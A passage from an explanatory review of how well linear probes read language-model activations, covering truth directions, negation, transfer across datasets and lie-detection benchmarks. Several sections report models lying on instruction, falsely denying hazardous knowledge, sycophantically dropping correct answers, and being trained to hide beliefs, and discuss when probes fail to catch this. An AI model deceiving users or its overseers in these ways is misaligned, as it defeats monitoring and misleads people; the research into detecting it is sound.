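| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone can predict a surprising amount about a place's location, partly because some names include a larger region, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still achieved most of the possible improvement over spelling alone for world and US places, so Llama-2 evidently adds a lot of knowledge about where things are.

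The New York City scores don't support the same conclusion, because the smaller model's probe scored below the floor and the larger model's was within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's better score to suggest that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities, but a larger model might just make better use of the borough names and numbers in the text. Their own results also suggest this. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. When they left a whole borough out of the probe's training data, the largest model's error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

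Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only spelling doesn't rule out every shortcut. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that if a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still predict roughly where the place is by learning each country's coordinates from the labels. When they held out whole countries, the largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones.

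Truth is much harder to predict from wording. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that large models represent the truth of statements along linear directions. On nine of its datasets, Garg's text classifiers had accuracies between 0.45 and 0.65, where guessing gives about 0.5. However, they reached 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another, and 0.97 on the "smaller than" version. When the first number is high, "larger than" is usually true, so a classifier can do well by learning which number words are high. A probe trained and tested on these comparisons therefore provides little evidence about whether the model represents truth.

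Testing on another dataset can remove such cues. A text classifier trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97% on both Llama-2 13B and 70B. Cues can also reverse. When trained on "larger than" statements alone, the text classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because a high first number usually makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false. The 13B model's probe got only 7% of the "smaller than" statements right, so it had probably learned much the same cue. The 70B model's probe got 55% right.

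The probes for user attributes did worst. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B. They instructed language models to write training conversations that each reflected an assigned attribute. They used these reading probes to display the attribute and trained separate steering probes to change it.

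| Accuracy | Text floor | Reading probe | Steering probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe was within its floor's confidence interval, and every steering probe was below its floor. U isn't much use here because the headroom is so small. For example, the steering probe for education was only about four points below its floor, but its U is −1.17.

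A text classifier gets the same accuracy as the probes without using any of the model's layers. Chen and colleagues argued that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text, since accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, but those layers may just have gathered the revealing words at the token where the probe reads. Some of those words apparently reflected the style of the model that generated them, since text classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored only 0.76 to 0.90 on Llama-2-Chat's.

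Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users. When Chen and colleagues added the steering probes' directions to the activations, the answers to 30 questions per attribute matched the chosen attribute 93–100% of the time. In one case, with the user's status set to low, the model claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered them before. In a study with 19 real users, who were not told to reveal anything about themselves, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. These results are better evidence of a user model than the scores on synthetic conversations. The steering probes also changed answers more reliably than the reading probes, even though the steering probes were less accurate.

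### Conditional probing

Comparing two separate scores can hide what a layer contributes, because the layer may add something new while losing part of what the baseline provides. Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues used on ELMo, avoids this by giving the probe the baseline B together with the activations H:

conditional score = score on [B; H] − score on [B; 0]

The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end, and the second probe has zeros in place of the activations. For example, if a probe's R² is 0.50 on the baseline, 0.40 on the activations and 0.70 on both, simple subtraction gives −0.10 (0.40 − 0.50) and conditional probing gives 0.20 (0.70 − 0.50).

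Simple subtraction and conditional probing gave different results for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. With subtraction, its later layers seemed to lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they lost only what the word vectors already provided, and that the information the model had added from context lasted into much deeper layers.

U has the same weakness as simple subtraction because it also uses a probe on the activations alone. With ideal predictors, it can understate what the activations add to the floor but can't overstate it. Conditional probing doesn't compare the gain with a ceiling. When Garg applied it to the meta-analysis task with linear predictors, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the changed data, as if the model had lost half of what it represented. But the headroom for linear predictors fell by about the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33,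 so the share recovered was about 0.95 both times.

Both methods depend on the choice of baseline. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear colour probe recovered 72% of the headroom above a baseline that used only the square's position and the move number, but 45% of the headroom above the no-flip baseline. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting several if there is no obvious choice.

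### Another model's activations

A text classifier starts with no knowledge of the world, so a probe that beats it may show only that the model has general knowledge any similar model would have. If the claim is that a model represents something about itself, a better control is a probe on a different model's activations for the same input.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this control to test whether a model's activations reveal if it is about to answer a question correctly. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. To predict whether Llama would be right, for example, they trained one linear probe on Llama's activations at the end of the question and others on the activations of Gemma, Qwen and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. All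 the probes had the same labels, which recorded whether Llama's answer was correct.

The table shows the AUROC from a model's own activations minus the best AUROC from another model's activations, averaged over layers. The first number in each cell is for all questions, and the second is for questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

| Own minus best other | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
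| Mintaka (facts) | 0.017 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.032 | −0.005 / 0.016 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.018 / 0.034 | 0.000 / 0.018 | −0.010 / 0.015 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 0.021 / 0.025 | −0.012 / 0.020 | −0.007 / 0.015 |
| MATH | −0.006 / −0.010 | −0.005 / −0.011 | 0.000 / −0.004 |
| GSM1K (mathematics) | −0.025 / −0.035 | −0.014 / 0.012 | −0.011 / −0.060 |

Across all questions, Gemma was the only model whose own activations had a significant advantage in predicting its success, and only for facts. Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' success, so they may just be more informative in general.

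But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Activations that predict Gemma's success will therefore usually predict Llama's too, which could hide any information found only in Llama's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by scoring the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On these questions, a model's own activations had a significant advantage in all nine factual comparisons, but still none in mathematics. The advantage for facts was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on whether that particular model retrieves the fact, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem comes from the problem itself and can be predicted equally well from another model's activations.

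Using a model's own activations instead of another model's gives a small advantage. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 from its own activations and 0.50 from the best other model's on questions where the results differed, compared with 0.75 and 0.73 on all questions. The advantage was larger at the best layer, reaching 0.08 for Gemma on TriviaQA. A bigger model, Qwen 3 32B, had a small advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka.

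It is also unclear which models' activations carry information about their own success. Suppose Gemma's activations indicate whether Gemma will succeed, while Llama's indicate only how hard the question is. A probe trained on Gemma's activations to predict Llama's success will learn to use Gemma's signal, because the two models usually succeed or fail on the same questions. When their results differ, that signal pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction, so a probe trained on Llama's activations does better on those questions even though those activations contain no information specific to Llama's success. The result is therefore good evidence that some of these models carry information about their own success, but weaker evidence that each of them does.

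Much of what the probes detect seems to be familiarity with the topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran those through the model, and trained probes to predict whether the model would answer the full question correctly. These probes kept 54% of the full-question probes' lead over chance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH. They performed at chance on GSM1K, whose problems are mostly about everyday things such as savings accounts.

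## Does a ceiling measured on one dataset hold on another?

A ceiling measured on one dataset usually doesn't hold on another. Researchers normally train and test a supervised probe on the same dataset, so the probe can use any pattern that correlates with the labels there, even one that is missing or reversed elsewhere. Its score is a fair measure for that dataset, but safety researchers mostly want to know whether a model represents truth or deception the same way across many situations. So they also measure transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another.

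### Different kinds of lies

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, contains lies that open-weight language models told in several settings. A false reply isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may not know better, so the labels depend on what the model says at other times. For lies told on instruction, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives this rule: a reply is a lie if the model gets a statement wrong after an instruction to deceive but otherwise gets it right. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of the benchmark's settings:

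| Setting | What the model lies about | When a reply counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is human | On instruction, it claims something that contradicts its established belief |
| Gender secret | The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | It denies knowing the gender but shows that it knows in parallel tests |
| Harm pressure, choice | Multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, in a harmful context | It picks an answer that contradicts its established belief |
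| Harm pressure, knowledge | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | It denies knowing but has shown that it knows |

They took activations from Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, at 20% and 66% of its depth. To get a ceiling for each dataset, they trained an "upper-bound" logistic regression on half of it and tested on the other half. The other probes learned from different data, which included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of honest and deceptive replies. The table gives the AUROC at the shallower layer and then at the deeper one:

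| AUROC | Logistic regression | Polynomial, degree 2 | Follow-up probe | Upper-bound probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
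| Mean | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The upper-bound probe averages 0.93, while logistic regression trained on other data averages 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The two probes also use different tokens. Logistic regression uses activations averaged over the model's reply, while the upper-bound probe uses the last token of a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The follow-up probe is a better comparison because it uses the same token as the upper-bound probe but was trained on other data. It averages only 0.41, so the choice of token doesn't explain the gap.

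The averages also hide a strong signal with the wrong sign. On the knowledge questions, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.14 at the shallower layer, so reversing its scores would give 0.86. Reversing the scores wherever the AUROC is below 0.5 would raise the average for logistic regression from 0.47 to 0.73, though it would also slightly raise the average of a useless probe. Using the probe as a lie detector would require labels from the new dataset to show whether to reverse the scores, but the probe did find something relevant.

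Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation may be that a probe trained on fabrications responds to confident, detailed claims. These would be more common in the honest replies here, because the lies are denials and many of the honest replies presumably admit to knowing something. When the researchers trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, the omission probe did best on this dataset at both depths, which makes sense if the lies consist of leaving something out.

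The same pattern could also inflate the ceiling, because a probe trained on the dataset itself could get much of its 0.94 by distinguishing denials from admissions. Moustafa and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a text-only classifier. The ceiling also depends on the model. For Gemma 2 27B, the upper-bound probe averaged 0.77 across the four datasets, and logistic regression trained on other data averaged 0.50.

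Anthropic says detectors may also transfer poorly because they learn the wrong features from "off-policy" lies, meaning lies the model did not produce itself. How a model comes to lie does seem to matter. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts caused the lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, both probes did much worse. The only detector that stayed strong read the models' written reasoning. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

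### Negated statements

Truth probes have a longer record of transfer tests, beginning with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on LLaMA 30B's activations for statements about six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. On statements about scientific facts, a subject the probes had not seen, they were right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to 37–41% on statements of the same kind that contained "not".

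A probe that ignored the "not" and judged the rest of the sentence would get about 18% right, so these probes scored between that and chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had found some property that correlated with truth in the training data, such as being "true and containing no negation".

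*The Geometry of Truth* suggests that another such property could be how likely the text is. Because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, the true statement "Paris is in France" is likely text, but the false statement "Paris is not in France" is also fairly likely. For Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. A probe for likely text would therefore look like a truth probe on the original statements but fail on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these probes did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely.

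To remove such cues, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites. Adding negations to the city statements improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes now worked on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, although most of the test datasets looked nothing like number comparisons. Transfer was also better in the 13B and 70B models than in the 7B model. This was good evidence that the larger models represent something that different kinds of factual statements have in common.

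Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failures with two directions. They approximated the activations of each statement as:

activations ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. So t_P represents an XOR of truth and negation, much like the colour of a disc in Othello.

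This model predicts when a probe will fail. In affirmative statements, true and false differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe that uses the difference between their averages will point along t_G + t_P. In negated statements, true and false differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's average score for negated true statements, minus its average for negated false ones, is therefore:

(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

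If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe works on negations. If they are equally long, it can't tell true negations from false ones on average, and if t_P is longer, it labels true negations false and false ones true.

All three cases seem to occur within a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variance t_P and t_G explain in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on its own dataset from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it worked well in the middle layers. The ceiling was about the same at layer 7 as in the middle layers, while transfer to the negated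 statements went from almost completely wrong to good.

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen much the same sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned.

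Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier from this account. It estimates t_G from affirmative and negated statements together, finds a separate direction for whether a statement is negated, and applies logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression and CCS on LLaMA3-8B:

| Accuracy (%) | Unseen topics | Statements with "and" or "or" | Lies in role-play |
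|---|---|---|---|
| Two-direction classifier | 93.9 | 75.1 | 95 |
| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.2 | 79 |
| CCS | 82.3 | 69.7 | 73 |

In the role-play test, the model played characters such as an estate agent trying to sell a house with termites. The test had 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies. (The conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give 93.8% for the same kind of test.) Logistic regression did as well as the other method on unseen topics but scored 16 points lower on the lies, even though both learned from the same kind of activations. In this case, the activations contained a direction that transferred, but ordinary training did not find it.

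The advantage didn't carry over to Liars' Bench. When Moustafa and colleagues tested a probe based on the same idea, it averaged an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

### Harder tasks and unusual wording

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work a model must do to judge a statement. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists. The model can judge a two-city list by checking each city separately, without counting, which may be why the probe didn't transfer.

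At layer 25, probes trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities but did much worse on equations with two or three operations. Transfer evidently depends less on a shared subject than on whether the model can judge the statement easily. But some of these failures have little to do with transfer. With one version of the prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59, so there was hardly anything for another probe to find. Harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues couldn't rule out an effect of length.

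Adding a question to the prompt also changes the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual statement, the probe directions became almost perpendicular to those for the statements alone. A measured ceiling is therefore specific to the prompt, as well as to the dataset and layer.

The ceiling can fall when the same facts are worded differently. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on each altered set rather than testing whether existing probes transferred, so the new probes could learn whatever cues the altered statements offered.

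On simple true and false statements, linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the text was altered. The AUROC tended to fall as the altered text became less probable under the model. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from many subjects, and it also appeared when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly. The model had the knowledge in some form, but a probe could extract less of it when the wording was unusual. A ceiling measured only on clean, textbook-like sentences would therefore overestimate how well any such probe could work on messier text.

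### One notion of truth or many?

Poor transfer has two plausible explanations. A model may have many local notions of correctness, such as one for recalled facts and another for arithmetic. Or it may have a general notion that probes fail to isolate because they fit cues specific to their dataset. The two explanations predict different results for some tests:

| Test | If the notions are local | If there is a general notion |
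|---|---|---|
| Train on one dataset, test on a very different one | Transfer fails | Transfer fails if the probe learned a local cue |
| Train on all datasets together, test on new examples from them | The probe can succeed by combining local directions | The probe succeeds |
| Train on many datasets, test on one left out | Transfer fails unless a similar dataset was included | Transfer succeeds and improves with variety |
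| Remove the shared directions and retrain | Each probe still works on its own dataset | Probes fail, except where a dataset has its own cues |

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence for local notions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the datasets that mainly test recall of facts, but not to or from biology or mathematics. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh also gave much lower scores than training on the seventh. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks didn't help.

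They also built a probe for each dataset as a weighted sum of the six probes trained on the other datasets, using labels from the target dataset to choose the weights. These combined probes still did worse than ordinary probes trained on the target dataset. At the default threshold, probes tested on a new dataset accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in a fifth of cases. A more cautious way of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

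However, the correctness of a model's own answers is a different property from the truth of a statement it reads. If a model represents its wrong answer as true, a probe that perfectly read that representation would label the answer true and be scored as wrong. Predicting the mistake requires other signals, such as how familiar the topic is to the model, and those could easily differ between biology and arithmetic. These results would therefore be unsurprising even if the model had a single representation of truth.

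The angles between probes are even weaker evidence. Azizian and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports cosines mostly below 0.17, and never above 0.31, between the correctness directions for three tasks in five models. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the size of the activations in Azizian and colleagues' main model, have a typical cosine of about 0.017. Values of 0.3 or 0.5 are low, but they are far above what unrelated directions would give if all the dimensions mattered equally.

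In practice the dimensions don't matter equally, because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, corrected for this by weighting the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

The corrected measure is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) on two independent activations with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The ordinary cosine between the weights is −0.98, but the scores have a correlation of 0.98, so the probes almost always agree. The corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between the datasets of Ying and colleagues, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But it doesn't explain much about why transfer fails, because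 two probes whose scores are correlated on a dataset can, almost by definition, replace each other there.

Ying and colleagues tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset, and probes trained on one kind of statement generally worked on the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Probes transferred better in the base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. In the base versions of the 70B and 8B models, probes trained on statements other than the ethical ones had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

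A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that training on single datasets misses it. But we would see the same result if each dataset had its own truth direction and varied little along the others, because adding the directions together would then give a probe that works on all of them. Azizian and colleagues found that summing their seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

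In one of the datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements in it as lies, since they violate what the user expects. The joint probe did well on this dataset too, so it can't have been measuring literal truth alone. It may have measured whether a statement is honest in context, or it may have combined several unrelated cues.

Ying and colleagues then removed the shared directions and trained new probes on what remained. These probes still had high accuracy on the kind of statement they were trained on, but were near chance on the others. Bürger and colleagues had similarly found that true and false statements about cities remained separable after they removed both t_G and t_P. The remaining directions could represent notions of truth specific to each kind of statement. But a language model wrote most of the statements that Ying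 and colleagues used, and small differences in wording between the true and false ones would produce the same result.

There is also direct evidence that probes miss general directions because they learn cues specific to one dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as 16 characters: eight deceptive (such as a "spin doctor"), seven honest (such as a "fact checker") and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions along which the characters differed. They did the same with characters who flatter or criticise the user.

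They then trained probes on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, reducing each activation vector to its position along three of the character directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, but some did worse on the dataset they had been trained on. The datasets had between 84 and 599 training examples, and the activations have 3,072 dimensions, so a probe on the full activations could have fitted any labels. Reducing the dimensions removed cues that raised the score within a dataset and lowered it on others, so a probe with a lower ceiling on its own dataset can transfer better.

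The evidence for a general notion of truth is strongest for short factual statements, at least in the middle layers of larger models. Probes trained on numbers or cities work on Spanish translations, and many of the failures on negations disappear in later layers or with more varied training data. For lies, and for the correctness of a model's own answers, results depend heavily on the variety of the training data. Azizian and colleagues had no success with six datasets. According to Ying and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) found that accuracy fell by about 25% on new data after training on a single dataset, but that training on more than 40 gave robust transfer. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on their large collection of transcripts also transferred well to AI agents with hidden tasks.

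A general notion would explain this improvement with variety, but local notions could also explain it, because a larger collection is more likely to include something similar to the test dataset. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to leave whole kinds of lie, and anything resembling them, out of the training data while keeping the rest as varied as before.

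## Can other ways of questioning the model beat a supervised probe?

Other methods sometimes get more correct answers out of a model than a supervised probe does, so the probe's score isn't always a ceiling. If such a method reads the same activations as the probe, then the probe missed something in them. If the method has the model read a question or write out its reasoning first, the model produces new activations, and the answer may not have existed in the ones the probe read.

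| Method | What it reads | Does the model compute further? | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | Output scores from the same run | No | None |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | The same activations, rewritten as a longer list of features | No | Yes |
| Asking the model about a text | Output scores after the question | Yes | None |
| Prompted probe | Activations after the question | Yes | Yes |
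| Worked examples in the prompt | Output scores after the examples | Yes | A few |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The answer after the written reasoning | Yes, often at length | None |
| Fine-tuning | Outputs of a model with new weights | Yes, and the model itself changes | Yes |

### Hidden knowledge

Some of the best evidence that a probe can get more out of a model than its outputs do comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question q and a score S:

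K = share of (correct, wrong) answer pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)

K is the AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score.

The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer. One example, for Gemma 2 9B, is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

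| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight correct-wrong pairs, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. At the usual threshold of 0.5, though, it would reject every answer, including the correct ones, so K measures only how well a score ranks answers to the same question.

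The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and had another language model grade them. The training and test questions shared no people, companies or other entities, so the probe couldn't learn the test facts from its labels. The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, or 40% overall. (If the best external score had a K of 0.5, a 40% gap would mean a K of 0.7 for the probe.) In a smaller test on Qwen3 32B, the gap was 12.5%.

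For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer by hand. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never generated it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the correct answer.

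Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because a better internal score might reveal more knowledge. But the external scores are lower bounds too, since a better prompt or written reasoning might help the model rank the answers more accurately. The measured gap between internal and external scores is therefore the difference between two lower bounds, and the true gap could be larger or smaller.

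P(True) was the best external score throughout. The probe's lead over it is more impressive because P(True) lets the model do more computation, by having it read a question about the answer before responding. But the probe had the advantage of learning from labels, which P(True) didn't use.

Some errors may leave little in a model's activations for a probe to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. When a false answer draws on real associations with the subject, its activations largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detection methods fail.

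### When the answer is in the output scores

A probe can beat a model's answers by a wide margin even when the outputs contain most of the same information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

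This looks like hidden knowledge, but the answer YES is only a summary of the model's output. Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The logit margin is:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the choice is between these two words, the model answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. All 1,200 margins were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it always chose YES. But valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers fitted this threshold on other logical structures, but using the median margin instead worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

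The margin is a linear probe on the last layer. It equals u·h, where h is the last layer's activation vector after normalisation and u is the difference between the output weights for YES and NO. The model learned these weights during training, whereas an ordinary probe learns its weights from labels.

Larger models had little need for the new threshold:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
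| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's free answers were worse mostly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over the margin, calculated before rounding, fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Even so, the probe gave the right answer on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

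Not all of the probe's 0.964 AUROC reflects logical reasoning. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the conclusion alone still scored 0.817, because an invalid conclusion can sound implausible by itself. For edits that only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This comparison is much better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

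Other studies also find a large overlap between probes and outputs. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how well probes detect poor decisions in 14 models. Controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average, but nothing on the output side could recover the rest. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to a detector based on outputs raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. On a second task the gain was at most 0.004, but the output-based detector was already close to perfect.

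### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than guessing:

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What they expect to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold or a better prompt |
| Misaligned readout | Near chance | Ranks well | Only a method that reads the activations |
| Nothing computed | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing |

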